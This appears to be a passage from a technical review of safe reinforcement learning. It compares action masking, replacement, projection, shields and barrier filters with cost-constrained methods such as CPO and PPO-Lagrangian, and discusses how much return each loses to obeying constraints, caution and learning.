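The benchmark is a poor test of how much reward an agent loses by obeying the safety constraint, because the point where the quadrotor should hover is itself safe. DQN with replacement scored −0.05 within the verified set, so obeying the constraint and any extra caution can together lower the score by at most 0.05. Most of the loss in the other rows must therefore come from learning. The clearest case is discrete PPO, which stayed safe and scored −0.11 without correction but scored −0.34 with projection.

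### Which action the agent learns from

After a correction, the training data can include the action the policy proposed or the one the filter executed. The designer can also record the proposed action with a penalty for needing correction, either alone or with the executed action. The table shows how these choices affected random replacement on the quadrotor.

| Recorded for learning | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
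|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39; 23% | −0.13; 2% | −0.19; 12% |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.28; 10% | −0.11; 0% | −0.21; 13% |
| Executed action | −0.43; 86% | −0.42; 82% | −0.18; 7% |
| Both | −0.36; 41% | −0.38; 32% | −0.21; 6% |

Recording only the executed action works badly with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. The policy gradient divides by the probability of the recorded action. For an action that the policy picks once in a hundred times, this gives a factor of 100, which normally offsets the action's rarity. If the filter substitutes that action almost every time, the gradient overweights it about a hundredfold. The unsafe proposals also never appear in the data, so PPO does not learn to avoid them, and the filter still had to intervene in more than 80 per cent of steps. TD3 can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose,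 so which action was recorded mattered much less.

Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, and recommend recording executed actions only for algorithms that can learn from old data.

Projection has a further problem when the agent records its proposed actions. As with the filter in CBF-RL, different proposals can become the same safe action and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare making the filter part of the environment, so that the agent learns its effect from experience, with making it the last layer of the policy, so that the training algorithm differentiates through it.

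They proved that both arrangements have the same optimal value, so any difference in return between them comes from learning. Few other experiments isolate this effect. They trained TD3 and A2C (a simpler relative of PPO) seven times on each of four tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and navigation around obstacles.

With A2C, the two arrangements give identical updates and returns. With TD3, the filter inside the policy did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several training runs failed to converge. The derivative of the projection is zero in the direction that leads back to the safe set, so the policy gets no signal to move that way. Adding a penalty on the distance between proposed and executed actions fixed this, and the filter inside the policy then matched or beat the other arrangement, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

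Penalizing corrections can also hurt performance. In the obstacle task, the best safe path runs close to the obstacles, and every penalty Markgraf and colleagues tried slightly lowered A2C's return.

### Shields against cost constraints

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to test masking, replacement and projection side by side, so the newer work neither confirms nor overturns the 2022 ranking. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites that ranking without retesting it. The newer experiments mostly compare one kind of correction with limits on average cost.

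*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) makes this comparison on ten tasks, four of which have obstacles as a true forbidden region. The shield learns a dynamics model with error bars. It allows an action if the model predicts, with high confidence, that a backup controller can bring the system back to a verified set afterwards. Otherwise, it replaces the action with a failsafe action from the backup controller. The table shows the mean return over five runs and the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

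| Task | Goodall's shield | DMPS | MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2; 100% | 32.7; 100% | 8.3; 100% | 32.5; 100% | 32.9; 100% |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9; 100% | 20.2; 100% | −1.8; 100% | 15.3; 94% | 34.2; 0% |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7; 100% | 4.3; 100% | −0.7; 100% | 8.6; 90% | 33.4; 15% |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5; 100% | 11.3; 100% | −1.1; 100% | 8.6; 92% | 33.4; 0% |

MPS and DMPS are earlier shields that need the exact dynamics, so they ran without noise. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no model or backup controller, so the comparison is not on equal terms. The standard errors are also large, for example 6.4 for Goodall's shield on the third task. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have identical returns and standard errors on the last two tasks, which may be a copying mistake.

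On the first task, avoiding the obstacle barely lowers the return. On the second, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 34.2 but violated the constraint every time. The shield's result shows that a safe policy can reach at least 22.9, so if 34.2 is close to the best possible return, obeying the constraint lowers the return by at most about 11. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from obeying the constraint, from caution or from learning. MPS and DMPS were both always safe on the same noise-free task, so the 22-point difference between them comes from caution or learning.

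Correcting an agent's actions can greatly reduce its reward. In a cart-pole task that rewards a target speed, Goodall's shield earned 30.7, while CPO earned 152 and was safe 98 per cent of the time. CPO's rare violations can hardly explain a gap of that size. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller alone earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall attributes such limits to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of the verified set.

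Other shields lost little or no final return. In grid worlds, the budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained more slowly but reached or nearly reached the maximum return, and it achieved higher returns than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in every task. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents from fixed datasets. With large datasets, the shielded methods performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, which suggests that obedience and caution did little to reduce performance in those tasks. In the paper's Pacman game, the worst 1 per cent of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one.

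An unsafe agent may also earn more reward than any safe policy could. *CAPSULE* (2026) corrects actions using a learned model and had the fewest violations on Hopper. A Lagrangian method earned more reward there but had the most violations, and the paper attributes the extra reward to those violations. The comparison doesn't show how much of that extra reward a safe policy could have earned.

### Barrier filters and tail-risk limits

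Yun and colleagues come closest to separating all three costs in their experiments. They prove that the best policy their filter certifies earns no more than the best safe policy, and the difference is the caution cost. In their vehicle task, the cost of obedience is the error that the lane limit makes unavoidable. The learned backup policy tracked the path better than the hand-designed one. Both versions trained with the same kind of filter, so most of this improvement probably comes from less caution.

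The quadrotor tracked worse when the filter was added only after training. The filter permits the same actions either way, so the worse tracking comes from how the agent learned, in this case without the correction.

Violation counts can mislead if a filter covers fewer constraints than the benchmark does. In the control tasks of *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the barrier covers only some of the constraints that the environment scores, so the paper reports violations of the protected constraints separately from violations of any constraint.

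For tail-risk limits, the best-controlled comparison is the navigation study by He and colleagues, who gave every method the same TD3 algorithm, network and settings. SAC-Lagrangian, adapted to TD3, collided in 36 per cent of episodes, nine times as often as the best method that also limits the mean cost. How a method enforced its limit therefore mattered more than whether the limit was on the mean or the tail. None of these methods corrects actions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much return an agent loses to a filter's caution.

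### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a dispersion penalty with cost constraints, barrier filters, shields or tail-risk limits on a true forbidden region. The nearest match is *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), which tests a risk-sensitive method on a grid and a driving task with unsafe states. Its agent reached the goal with substantial probability and never entered an unsafe state, while two earlier safe-learning methods, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had many violations. But the comparison doesn't include a penalty on variance, Gini deviation or any similar measure. The experiments with noisy squares and zones compared dispersion penalties only with each other and with agents that had no safety rule, so it is unknown how much return these penalties would sacrifice at the same entry probability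 as a shield.
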